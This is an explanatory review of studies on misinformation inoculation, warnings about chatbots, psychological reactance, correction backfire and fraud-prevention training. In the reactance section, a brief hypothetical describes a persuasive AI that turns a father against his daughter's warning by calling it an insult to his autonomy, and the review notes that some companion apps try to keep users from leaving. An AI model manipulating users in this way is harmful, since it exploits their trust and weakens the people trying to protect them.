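The largest study seems a modest success because discernment rose and people still believed the true headlines, but hardly any lesson could have made them doubt those headlines. The true headlines said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union, and players had rated them 6.1 out of 7 before the game. The researchers had made up the false headlines, so players had to judge those without any memory of the news.

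A later study used true items that were about as obscure as the false ones, such as a report of low television ratings for the Super Bowl. This time, players became more suspicious of everything, and the small rise in their discernment could have been due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more suspicious. Yet in their own figures, discernment did rise among *Go Viral!* players, though only slightly more than in a comparison group that had learned nothing about misinformation.

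The result that was hardest for the critics to explain came from a study of 1,002 Indian adults, whose discernment clearly improved after they played *Bad News*. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier to judge. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either.

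Seabrooke and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect a fairly small improvement, but not a very small one. Each of their tests also contained only two true headlines, taken from the Indian study. That is too few to judge reliably whether someone recognises the truth, and they acknowledge that such small sets may explain why results in this field vary so much.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a new experiment that also found more suspicion and little if any gain in discernment. It notes that the suspicion is ambiguous, since players may believe true posts less after the game or may only have become more reluctant to give high ratings.

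*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) later reached the opposite conclusion from far more data. The researchers reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious or more gullible overall. Including videos can't fully explain the disagreement, because they found the improvement for games too.

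A third analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no experiment has tested against each other. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives all made people more inclined to call news false, but none improved discernment.

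Its evidence on inoculation is much thinner than the total suggests. According to its supporting tables, the main comparison included 19,260 people, of whom only 729 had received an inoculation. The estimated change in d′ was 0.002, with a plausible range of −0.13 to 0.14, so the analysis could easily have missed a small benefit. It also converted rating scales to yes-or-no answers, treating midpoint answers as missing and excluding the people who gave them. Exclusions for missing answers removed about 28% of participants. *Bad News* studies normally use a seven-point scale, which has a midpoint, so the losses may have been especially heavy among inoculated people.

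In the network meta-analysis, only paying people for correct answers clearly improved discernment. It raised d′ by about 0.20 and left c almost unchanged. This suggests that people sometimes fail to tell true from false because they don't try hard enough, not because they lack the skill.

Simchon and colleagues have the most evidence on inoculation itself. But Stafford points out that all of it comes from experiments by the method's own supporters, and Simchon's co-author Sander van der Linden also co-wrote the first study of *Bad News*. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them doesn't remove it. The critics also have a position to defend, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worked on both the 2023 reanalysis and the Indian experiment. Stafford gives extra weight to a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, a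 separate team that collected its own data and found more scepticism without better discernment. Even so, he says the larger reanalysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

The choice of true items seems to matter more than the number of participants. If the true items are too famous, no lesson can damage belief in them, and every lesson looks precise. If they are as obscure as the false ones, people have little besides style to judge them by, and a lesson about style may mislead them. Reputable newspapers also publish highly polarised coverage, as Seabrooke and colleagues note, so someone who has learned to treat polarisation as a sign of fake news will sometimes distrust accurate reporting.

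Results also vary by lesson. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three short videos with 1,583 people in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*. All three helped viewers detect manipulative content and left their view of other content unchanged, but only the video about polarisation significantly improved their ability to tell the two kinds apart. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but did not help them judge false statements in favour of climate action.

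For now, it is reasonable to expect a good lesson to improve discernment slightly. But to know whether a particular lesson does, its designers would have to test it on true messages that people could plausibly doubt.

### When the AI is right

The harm of misplaced suspicion toward a chatbot is easiest to see when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to persuade people of the economists' view and not to invent evidence.

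Before the conversation, one group saw a blank waiting screen. A second read a general note that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Two others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these two groups also read about donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that seemed to favour that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of the party's leading politicians.

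The photographs were authentic and the details about Altman were true. There were enough of them to portray the same chatbot as left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing beforehand and by 0.86 among those who had read the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced the correction by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The milder political warning reduced it by 23%, and the general note made no detectable difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning.

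People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the unwarned group, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Afterwards, they trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so the warning's downsides may last beyond the conversation.

The warning succeeded at reducing persuasion, but by the definition of backfire used here it left people worse off, because they held on to more of their mistakes. "Mistakes" here were views that differed from those of mainstream economists, a standard some people would dispute on a subject such as buying American-made goods.

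The experiment also measured only the equivalent of hits, because DiGiuseppe and Robison did not include a chatbot that argued for something false. A test of selective resistance needs both kinds of chatbot, and the same warning might have usefully protected people against a false argument. But it's hard to see how this warning could have improved discernment, because people learned that the chatbot might be against them without learning anything that would help them work out which of its claims were wrong.

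A more useful warning would tie suspicion to something a person can check. For example, a saver told that "this assistant earns a commission on the funds it recommends" would know to compare fees elsewhere, but would have no reason to doubt its explanation of compound interest. No experiment described here has tested whether such warnings work better, so this remains a suggestion.

### Discrediting AI as a source

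Some campaigns go further and teach people that AI-generated information in general is unreliable. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested this approach in two experiments with 1,223 people. Participants read a misleading AI-written article, some after receiving an inoculation designed to lower their trust in AI as a source.

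The inoculation lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. This fits another finding by the team, that the article swayed people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. If people weren't relying on the author's reputation, damaging it would not help them much. A short disclaimer saying AI-generated information may be misleading, like those on many real platforms, had no effect either.

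Correcting the article's content worked much better and clearly reduced the article's influence. When people received both the inoculation and the correction, the influence disappeared. So discrediting the source may provide some additional benefit when people also learn what is wrong with the message. Used alone, it could leave people believing the misleading text and also make them less willing to believe an accurate answer later.

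The political warning reduced persuasion and this inoculation did not, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why. One possible reason is that people who suspect a political opponent have a motive to argue, whereas people who hear that a technology is unreliable do not. Another is that people can argue back in a conversation but not with an article.

### Reading less of it without believing less of it

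Advice might also protect people by changing which messages they choose to read. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 3,007 Americans, split almost equally between the two main parties. Half read a lesson about "fake experts", people who seem knowledgeable about a subject but have no expertise in it. The lesson's main example was the tobacco industry's efforts to dispute the dangers of smoking, and it explained that others use the same trick about climate change and genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline.

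Everyone then saw headlines on both subjects. Some reported the views of real experts, and others relied on people such as science graduates with no training in climate research. The lesson made people less likely to say they would click on the unreliable headlines, but no more likely to say they would click on the reliable ones. It also made them believe the fake experts' claims less, but didn't consistently make them believe the real experts' claims more. In signal detection terms, false alarms fell and hits stayed about the same, which is closer to advice A than to advice B.

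Next, the researchers gave participants a misleading article about one of the two subjects. The lesson did not detectably reduce the harm the article did to the accuracy of people's beliefs. It did make beliefs about climate change more accurate overall, but not beliefs about modified food. Inattention is unlikely to explain the lack of protection, because 93% of those who had read the lesson could still name the fake-expert trick at the end of the study. They had also avoided headlines that used the trick.

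This is a problem for advice about AI because people have fewer chances to avoid a chatbot's message. A newspaper reader can skip a dubious headline, but a chatbot mixes its claims with the information the person asked for. The closest equivalent to skipping the headline is deciding beforehand which assistant to use, or whether to ask one about the subject at all.

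## When does advice to resist provoke defiance?

Telling people to stay away from a chatbot means asking them to give something up, which they sometimes resent. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory in 1966, called reactance, that offers an explanation. Much of the later research is about health campaigns, which sometimes lead people to do the opposite of what the campaign recommends.

### From a freedom to defiance

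*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes the four parts of reactance theory. The first is a freedom, which is anything a person believes they may do, feel or think, as long as they know they have it and feel able to use it. The second is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to use. Even an attempt at persuasion can count. The threat produces reactance, which is stronger when the freedom is more important. Reactance then makes the person want to restore the freedom.

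People can restore a freedom directly, by drinking after a message against drinking or by refusing a flu vaccination after a message in favour of it. They can also restore it indirectly, by growing fonder of the threatened option, watching others enjoy it, denying that there is any danger, or thinking less of whoever gave the warning.

Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot every evening and her sister tells her to delete it. She might use it more, decide she likes it better than before, or conclude that her sister is jealous. Someone who has never used a chatbot has much less to defend. If Brehm was right, it should be easier to warn people before they form a habit.

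According to Fransen and colleagues, persuasion can threaten people's freedom to hold a view, to change it, or to avoid taking any position. A chatbot that keeps asking whether it should place the order threatens a user's freedom to stay undecided. A relative who insists that nobody should believe chatbots also threatens the user's freedom to agree with one.

Some people are also more prone to reactance. Reynolds-Tylus describes them as resisting rules and wanting a lot of autonomy, and reports that they are more likely to smoke and to resist health messages. A forceful warning may therefore work worst on some of the people who take the most risks.

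### Measuring anger and objections

For decades researchers had no accepted way to measure reactance. Brehm believed nobody could observe it directly, so researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. When a message failed, they could say it had provoked reactance, and that explanation was hard to disprove.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen reported two experiments, one on flossing and one on students' drinking. They compared four descriptions of reactance: counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, and both combined so closely that their effects can't be separated. The last, known as the intertwined model, fitted the data best in both experiments. Anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally, and together they accounted for the whole effect of the threat to people's freedom on their attitudes and intentions.

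In their method, people rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders remove feelings and irrelevant remarks, then count the remaining negative thoughts.

Researchers measure the threat to freedom separately from anger, because a reader may be annoyed by something else, such as spelling mistakes. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the usual statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." If people agree with these statements and also report anger and objections, reactance is a reasonable explanation.

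Stephen Rains, who also worked on the inoculation meta-analysis, tested the model in 2013 on 20 studies with 4,942 people. The version in which anger and counterarguing are intertwined again fitted best. He and a colleague had earlier tested a version in which anger comes first and leads to counterarguing, and it did less well. But the measure captures only what people feel and think just after reading a message, so it can't show whether someone annoyed by advice is still ignoring it months later.

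### When the anger lands on the adviser

Reactance against a pushy chatbot makes users harder to persuade, but it doesn't help them judge whether the chatbot is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read a political warning argued back more and kept more of their economic misconceptions.

Telling a user "You must not trust this chatbot" can turn the same reaction against the adviser. The warning may backfire if the user restores their freedom by thinking less of the adviser and liking the chatbot more. Fraud victims sometimes defend the fraudster against people trying to help them, which may be a similar reaction.

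The chatbot may also sound less controlling than the adviser. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) asked 158 people in the United States to imagine that they were about to ignore good advice, for example by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The blunt version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third version pretended to let its disapproval slip out and then softened it. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

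| Chatbot's style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Disapproval that "slips out" | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The blunt version raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations and the sense of threat by 0.77 compared with the polite one. These are fairly large differences, but even the blunt chatbot did not make most people very angry, since average anger was well below the middle of the scale. The polite messages also tended to give a reason or a specific alternative, so politeness may not explain the whole difference. Participants were also reacting to imagined choices, with nothing at stake.

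A user who gets polite suggestions from a chatbot and orders from a relative may well conclude that the relative is the controlling one. A persuasive AI could encourage this conclusion. If a man mentions that his daughter wants him to stop asking the AI about money, it could reply that he is an adult and can make up his own mind, which sounds respectful and makes his daughter's warning look like an insult. This example is hypothetical, but some companion apps already try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

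### How much wording matters

The broadest recent evidence on wording comes from *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combines 33 studies. Controlling language, such as "you must", increased reactance compared with gentler language, with a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The correlation was 0.21 for anger and 0.17 for negative thoughts. Stressing the benefits of following the advice rather than the costs of ignoring it made no detectable difference.

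Angrier people were less persuaded, as were people with more negative thoughts, but these correlations were also modest (−0.23 and −0.18). Multiplying the correlations along the chain suggests that controlling language, by provoking anger, reduces persuasion by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a correlation of about −0.05). This estimate assumes that each link is causal, and wording may also matter in other ways. But a change of tone is unlikely to make people accept advice they have other reasons to reject.

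Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, reached broadly similar conclusions from 35 health studies with 10,658 people, although results varied widely between studies. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the team classified the experimenters' messages as forceful if they contained commands such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice. Gentler messages used words such as "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting one "must" from a forceful leaflet may achieve little.

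These comparisons are between forceful and gentle messages, as in Cox and colleagues' experiment. They show that gentle wording is usually better, but not that forceful advice is worse than no advice.

### Telling people that they are free to choose

One common remedy is to end a message by reminding readers that the decision is theirs, but Reynolds-Tylus reports mixed results. A reminder made students feel less threatened by a message about exercise. In a study of recycling, it helped when the message was forceful but not when it was already mild. In radio advertisements for organ donation, it made no difference, perhaps because the reminder had under ten words, whereas the earlier ones had more than fifty.

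Offering a real choice looks somewhat more promising, though few studies have tested it. People felt less threatened by a message about skin cancer when it suggested two forms of protection instead of one. In another study, people read about five ways to save energy or water. Those who could choose the ones that suited them showed less reactance than those who had to do all five.

A related technique is to add "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request, such as asking a stranger for bus fare. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies with more than 22,000 people. It found that the phrase doubled the chance that people would say yes, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

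That result now looks much less secure. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and at first found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.40. In one check, they estimated that only 6% of such experiments should produce a statistically significant result, close to what chance alone would give.

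The phrase, if it works, makes people more likely to comply. A chatbot that says "of course, it's entirely up to you" after recommending a product may be using the same technique, so the sentence isn't evidence that the chatbot has no stake in the user's decision.

Stories can reduce reactance too. Reynolds-Tylus describes a study in which viewers saw a television drama about teenage pregnancy as less of an attempt to persuade them than a factual programme, and those who noticed less persuasive intent felt less reactance. But people who warn others about hidden persuasion have a good reason not to hide their own intent to persuade.

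Another approach is to inoculate people against their own reactance. Adam Richards and John Banas warned people that a health message they were about to receive might feel like a threat to their freedom. In their first study, in 2015, this warning reduced both the sense of threat and reactance. In 2017, Richards and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in one experiment, and in another the warning helped only when the message used mild language. This is a serious limitation because forceful messages need the help most. In *Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication*, Karlsson, Mäki and colleagues tested the method with 710 people and a fictitious vaccine, and their results were also contrary to the earlier health research.

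Annoyance at a pushy persuader is sometimes useful, so teaching chatbot users to ignore it could make them easier to persuade. An adviser could instead address only the annoyance their own advice might cause, by saying "this may sound as if I'm telling you what to do" before giving a warning.

People who react badly to any instruction may respond better to questions than to a more carefully worded warning. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did considerably better when therapists were less directive (an effect of 0.79 standard deviations). Although this evidence comes from therapy, a worried son could try a similar approach by asking his mother what she likes about the chatbot and how she would know if it were wrong.

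### Rewriting a warning

Suppose a daughter discovers that the company running her father's chatbot earns commission on some of the funds the chatbot recommends. The table shows a controlling warning and a version that leaves him more freedom.

| Controlling | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "You must stop asking that chatbot about your pension." | "Before you move any money, you could compare its suggestion with another source." | A suggestion replaces an order, and he can keep using the chatbot. |
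| "It's manipulating you." | "The company behind it earns commission on some of the funds it recommends." | He gets a fact he can check, and nobody has called him gullible. |
| "No sensible person would trust it." | Nothing | The sentence insults him and gives him no information. |
| "Ring the adviser I found for you." | "You could look up the charges yourself, or ask a pensions helpline to explain them." | He has two options instead of one. |
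| "I don't want to hear any more about it." | "It's your pension, so it's your decision." | He keeps the final say, and the conversation stays open. |

The case for replacing orders with suggestions is fairly strong, but the case for the closing reminder is weak. The earlier evidence that general suspicion can make people reject good information also supports naming the commission. In one experiment, telling people that an AI intended to persuade them did not make them angrier, so disclosing a motive need not cause anger by itself.

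Gentle wording may leave people unsure what the adviser recommends or how serious the problem is. Reynolds-Tylus notes that explicit messages are clearer but also more threatening. The daughter can avoid some of this trade-off by being blunt about the facts and gentle about the decision. But if her father is about to transfer his savings to a stranger, telling him "Don't send it yet" is worth the risk of annoying him.

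### Do corrections make false beliefs stronger?

Advisers may also worry that correcting a false belief will strengthen it. Political scientists call this the backfire effect, a narrower meaning of "backfire" than the one used so far. It differs from reactance because a correction can state a fact without telling anyone what to do.

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made famous the idea that corrections can backfire. In its first experiment, 130 students read a news article about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added that investigators had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the correction reduced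 belief from 22% to 13%.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their original view than they had before. But their experiment included only 33 conservatives, so a handful of different answers would have removed the effect. When they ran a simpler version the next year, the correction made conservatives more accurate. By Nyhan's later count, the effect appeared in two of their five experiments.

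In a much larger study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Poynter (2016) reported that an early version, covering 36 issues, had found one backfire, on the Iraqi weapons. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections in the larger version significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

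Unreliable questions may explain many of the apparent reversals. If someone rates their belief in a false claim at 4 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks without having learned anything, a researcher who had corrected them in between might think the correction had backfired. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this using 21 false claims in two experiments of 388 and 532 people. They compared people who had read corrections with people who had only answered the same questions twice.

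No claim backfired more often among people who were corrected than among people who were not. Claims appeared to backfire most often when people answered questions about them least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73), and no more often when people considered them important or believed them strongly. In an earlier review, the same team found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from studies that measured a belief with a single question.

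*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reran a study that had reported another kind of backfire, in which repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar and so more believable. The rerun used several questions for each belief and did not reproduce the effect.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an exception among people who distrusted the source of a correction. They relied more on the false claim when they answered in their own words. One participant reasoned that if the source denied that a sports arena had caused a budget deficit, the arena probably had caused it. The effect did not appear on rating scales, so it is far from certain. But it suggests that a correction is riskier from someone the listener already distrusts, which may include an adviser who has spent weeks giving orders.

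Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. A meta-analysis of 75 studies on scientific subjects estimated an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue that the meta-analysis wrongly combined two different effects: how much a correction improves on leaving misinformation uncorrected, and how much of the misinformation's influence remains after the correction. Averaging the two can hide a real benefit. The original researchers reply in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that their method adjusted for overlap between the comparisons and used as much of the data as possible. Butler and colleagues have the better argument on whether corrections work, because a correction can help a great deal and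 still leave some damage behind. Even if the average benefit were close to zero, that would mean that corrections fail, not that they usually make beliefs worse.

True reversals therefore seem to be rare. Nyhan, who helped make the idea of backfire effects famous, calls them "extremely rare in practice" in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). Nobody can give a precise rate, but the risk is too small to justify withholding an accurate correction from someone a chatbot has misled.

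Nyhan thinks a bigger problem is that corrections wear off while the false messages continue. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level. A relative who corrects a chatbot's claim once has the same problem if the user goes back to the chatbot every day.

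## Which warnings and lessons protect people from fraud?

Fraudsters are the closest human equivalent of a persistent AI. A fraudster listens, changes the story when the target hesitates, and can ring again after a refusal. Many are also well practised. The National Institute of Justice's *Telemarketing Predators* (2005) describes interviews with 47 convicted telemarketers, who had spent an average of eight years in the trade. According to *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, 2021), fraudsters also use mass mailings to find out who responds, then approach those people more directly.

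The comparison with fraud is limited because people lose nothing by refusing everything a fraudster offers, whereas much of what an AI tells them is true. The most useful fraud studies for advice about AI are therefore those that also tested how people responded to honest offers.

### Warning past victims by telephone

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reports that the United States Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail fraud, had identified 895 such people. Volunteers phoned them from a call centre run by AARP, an American organisation for older people. The volunteers warned some people about the scam the researchers planned to imitate and others about a different scam, and asked a comparison group about television.

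Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang with a mock scam, saying that the person qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help with the application. The assistant only asked the person to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number straight away. The researchers sorted the answers into outright acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and outright refusal.

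The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* found that people were less likely to accept a scam outright if they had been warned about either the same scam or a different one. The same-scam warning produced more outright refusals, while the different-scam warning produced more sceptical acceptances. The same-scam warning worked at two weeks but not at four, when the different-scam warning was still effective.

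It's hard to say which warning was better. People who accepted sceptically still accepted, and a real fraudster would have had another chance to persuade them. But nobody can warn people about every scam in advance, so it is encouraging that a warning about one scam had some effect on another. The experiment does not show why that warning lasted longer. People may forget the details of a particular scam sooner than they lose a general sense of caution, but the difference comes from a single experiment and could be due to chance.

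The test was unusually realistic because people thought they were getting a real sales call. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) notes that the caller had worked as a professional telemarketer and that the researchers had not asked participants for consent. An earlier AARP study also supports telephone warnings. Volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists, and those who heard a warning were less receptive to a fraudulent pitch within the next five days. Neither study tested whether the warned people would also have turned down a genuine offer.

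### Remembering a warning at the right moment

A warning helps only if people think of it when the fraudster calls. In a Japanese police survey cited by Daiku and colleagues, 70.7% of scam victims already knew how the scam worked, yet 67.4% had not considered that they might be dealing with one.

Daiku and colleagues tried to reproduce this in an online experiment, analysing the results of 162 people. Participants first rated their interest in six psychological phenomena, supposedly to practise using the software. For half of them, one phenomenon was the "black background effect", which the researchers had made up. This half read that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that some con artists take advantage of this.

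Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water, in white letters on black, for 60 seconds. Some were told to read it carefully, and others had to do sums at the same time. The table shows how manipulative they found the advertisement and how much they wanted to buy the water, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Warning | How people read the advertisement | Perceived manipulation | Wish to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
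| Yes | Carefully | 5.01 | 2.33 |
| Yes | While doing sums | 4.47 | 2.78 |
| No | Carefully | 4.20 | 3.26 |
| No | While doing sums | 4.35 | 2.67 |

The warning made careful readers more suspicious but had no detectable effect on distracted ones. Of the 79 people who had read the warning, 76 could later pick it out of a list, so the distracted readers had not simply forgotten it. Correctly recalling its content was unrelated to how suspicious people had been, but those who said they had thought of the questionnaire while reading the advertisement were more suspicious.

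Careful reading alone did not protect people. Among those who got no warning, careful readers wanted the water more than distracted readers did. Similarly, someone who thinks hard about an AI's one-sided list of good arguments may become more convinced. To resist, they also need a reason to ask what the list leaves out.

The experiment also shows how a warning can backfire. The black background effect doesn't exist, so the people who paid most attention suspected an advertisement because of its colours. A false or outdated sign of manipulation could make careful chatbot users distrust good answers in the same way.

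Daiku and colleagues call their results inconclusive. The combination of warning and careful reading explained only about 2% of the variation in suspicion, and a much too small pilot study found no significant effect. Even so, the results fit the police survey and suggest that a warning is least likely to help someone who is tired, hurried or excited. The experiment tested only distraction, but *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* describes earlier experiments in which students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that set a time limit.

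### Short lessons about investment fraud

People who know more about scams seem to resist them better. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2023), researchers tried a mock impostor scam on 644 older adults. The 16.4% who engaged with it without scepticism had the lowest awareness of scams. But naturally cautious people may both learn more about scams and avoid them, so only a randomised trial can show whether teaching helps.

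Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested short lessons about fraud in a trial with 1,976 American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about five techniques fraudsters use: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts to make people feel obliged. A second group read the same information, and a third received no lesson. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got it again as a reminder, in the other format.

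Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in various offers if they had the money. The researchers adapted the fraudulent offers from real frauds and copied the genuine offers from a large brokerage.

| When and which lesson | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately: no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Immediately: text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Immediately: video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
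| After six months: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| After six months: text only | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| After six months: video only | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| After six months: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first the lessons reduced interest in fraudulent offers by more than two points and interest in genuine ones by about half a point. People became a little warier of investing in general, but mostly they got better at telling fraudulent offers from genuine ones. Six months later, people who had received one lesson were no better off than those who had received none. The reminder preserved about a quarter of the original benefit, without a detectable loss of interest in genuine offers.

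That is a good result for a few minutes of teaching, but six months later every group, including the one with the reminder, still preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones. The investments were also hypothetical, and nobody tried to talk participants out of their doubts.

The lessons helped some people much more than others. Nearly all the benefit of the reminder went to the two-thirds of participants with higher scores on tests of number skills, vocabulary and reasoning. In the lowest third, people who had only read the text rated the chance of losing money on the fraudulent offers 5.9 percentage points lower after six months than similar people with no lesson. The video showed no such pattern. Burke and colleagues think text-only lessons may be counterproductive for less sophisticated readers. The text result comes from one subgroup in one trial, so it needs repeating, but it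 is a good reason not to assume that giving a worried relative a leaflet can't hurt.

Other lessons have had mixed effects on people's ability to tell fraud from legitimate messages. *Spot the Scam* (2026) tested reading material and interactive training with younger and older adults. Both made people more likely to call an email a scam, but no better at telling scams from real emails. Kubilay and colleagues (2023) found that tips about fraudulent text messages helped people in Kenya catch more of them, but also led them to reject more legitimate messages. DeLiema and colleagues (2025) had better results when people practised on emails and websites and learned immediately whether they had judged each one correctly. This practice still helped two to three weeks later, when the benefit of written tips had gone. Neither the practice nor the tips made people rate legitimate content worse.

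*Spot the Scam* treats the extra caution as potentially useful, which is reasonable for email fraud because people can usually check a doubtful email from their bank by ringing the bank. But someone who becomes equally suspicious of everything a chatbot says might have to check hundreds of ordinary answers.

### Warnings and training at scale

Unlike these trials, a mass campaign can't make sure that people see the lesson. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn customers over 40 that criminals were phoning people and pretending to be from the bank, the police or the tax authorities. It told customers to hang up if a caller asked for their login code. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers over the six months before and after the warning, and found no evidence that it had reduced fraud.

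The message described the right danger, since about 60% of the fraud cases involved criminals obtaining login details by telephone. Jensen and colleagues suggest that customers may not have noticed the message or may have forgotten it by the time the call came. People who see a warning can also assume it isn't meant for them, as some victims in the *Mental States* interviews did with payment warnings. An anti-fraud expert at the bank pointed out that a bank undermines its own message when it tells people not to trust callers from the bank. A company that uses its chatbot to warn people about chatbots would have the same problem.

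Mailing material to people known to be at risk has worked slightly better. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues worked with the Postal Inspection Service to send letters, brochures and flyers to households that had already fallen for mail fraud. Over the next four months, these households were less likely to respond to another mail scam than households that received nothing, but the effect was small.

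The most sobering evidence comes from a hospital system in California. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The health system randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a comparison group, which saw only an error page after clicking.

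On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with training. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before.

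The training had a weak effect partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of the sessions. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. People who completed more of the non-interactive lessons were more likely to click later. The lessons might have backfired, or this might only reflect who completes them. In an earlier study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at another organisation, those assigned to training clicked more often than those without it.

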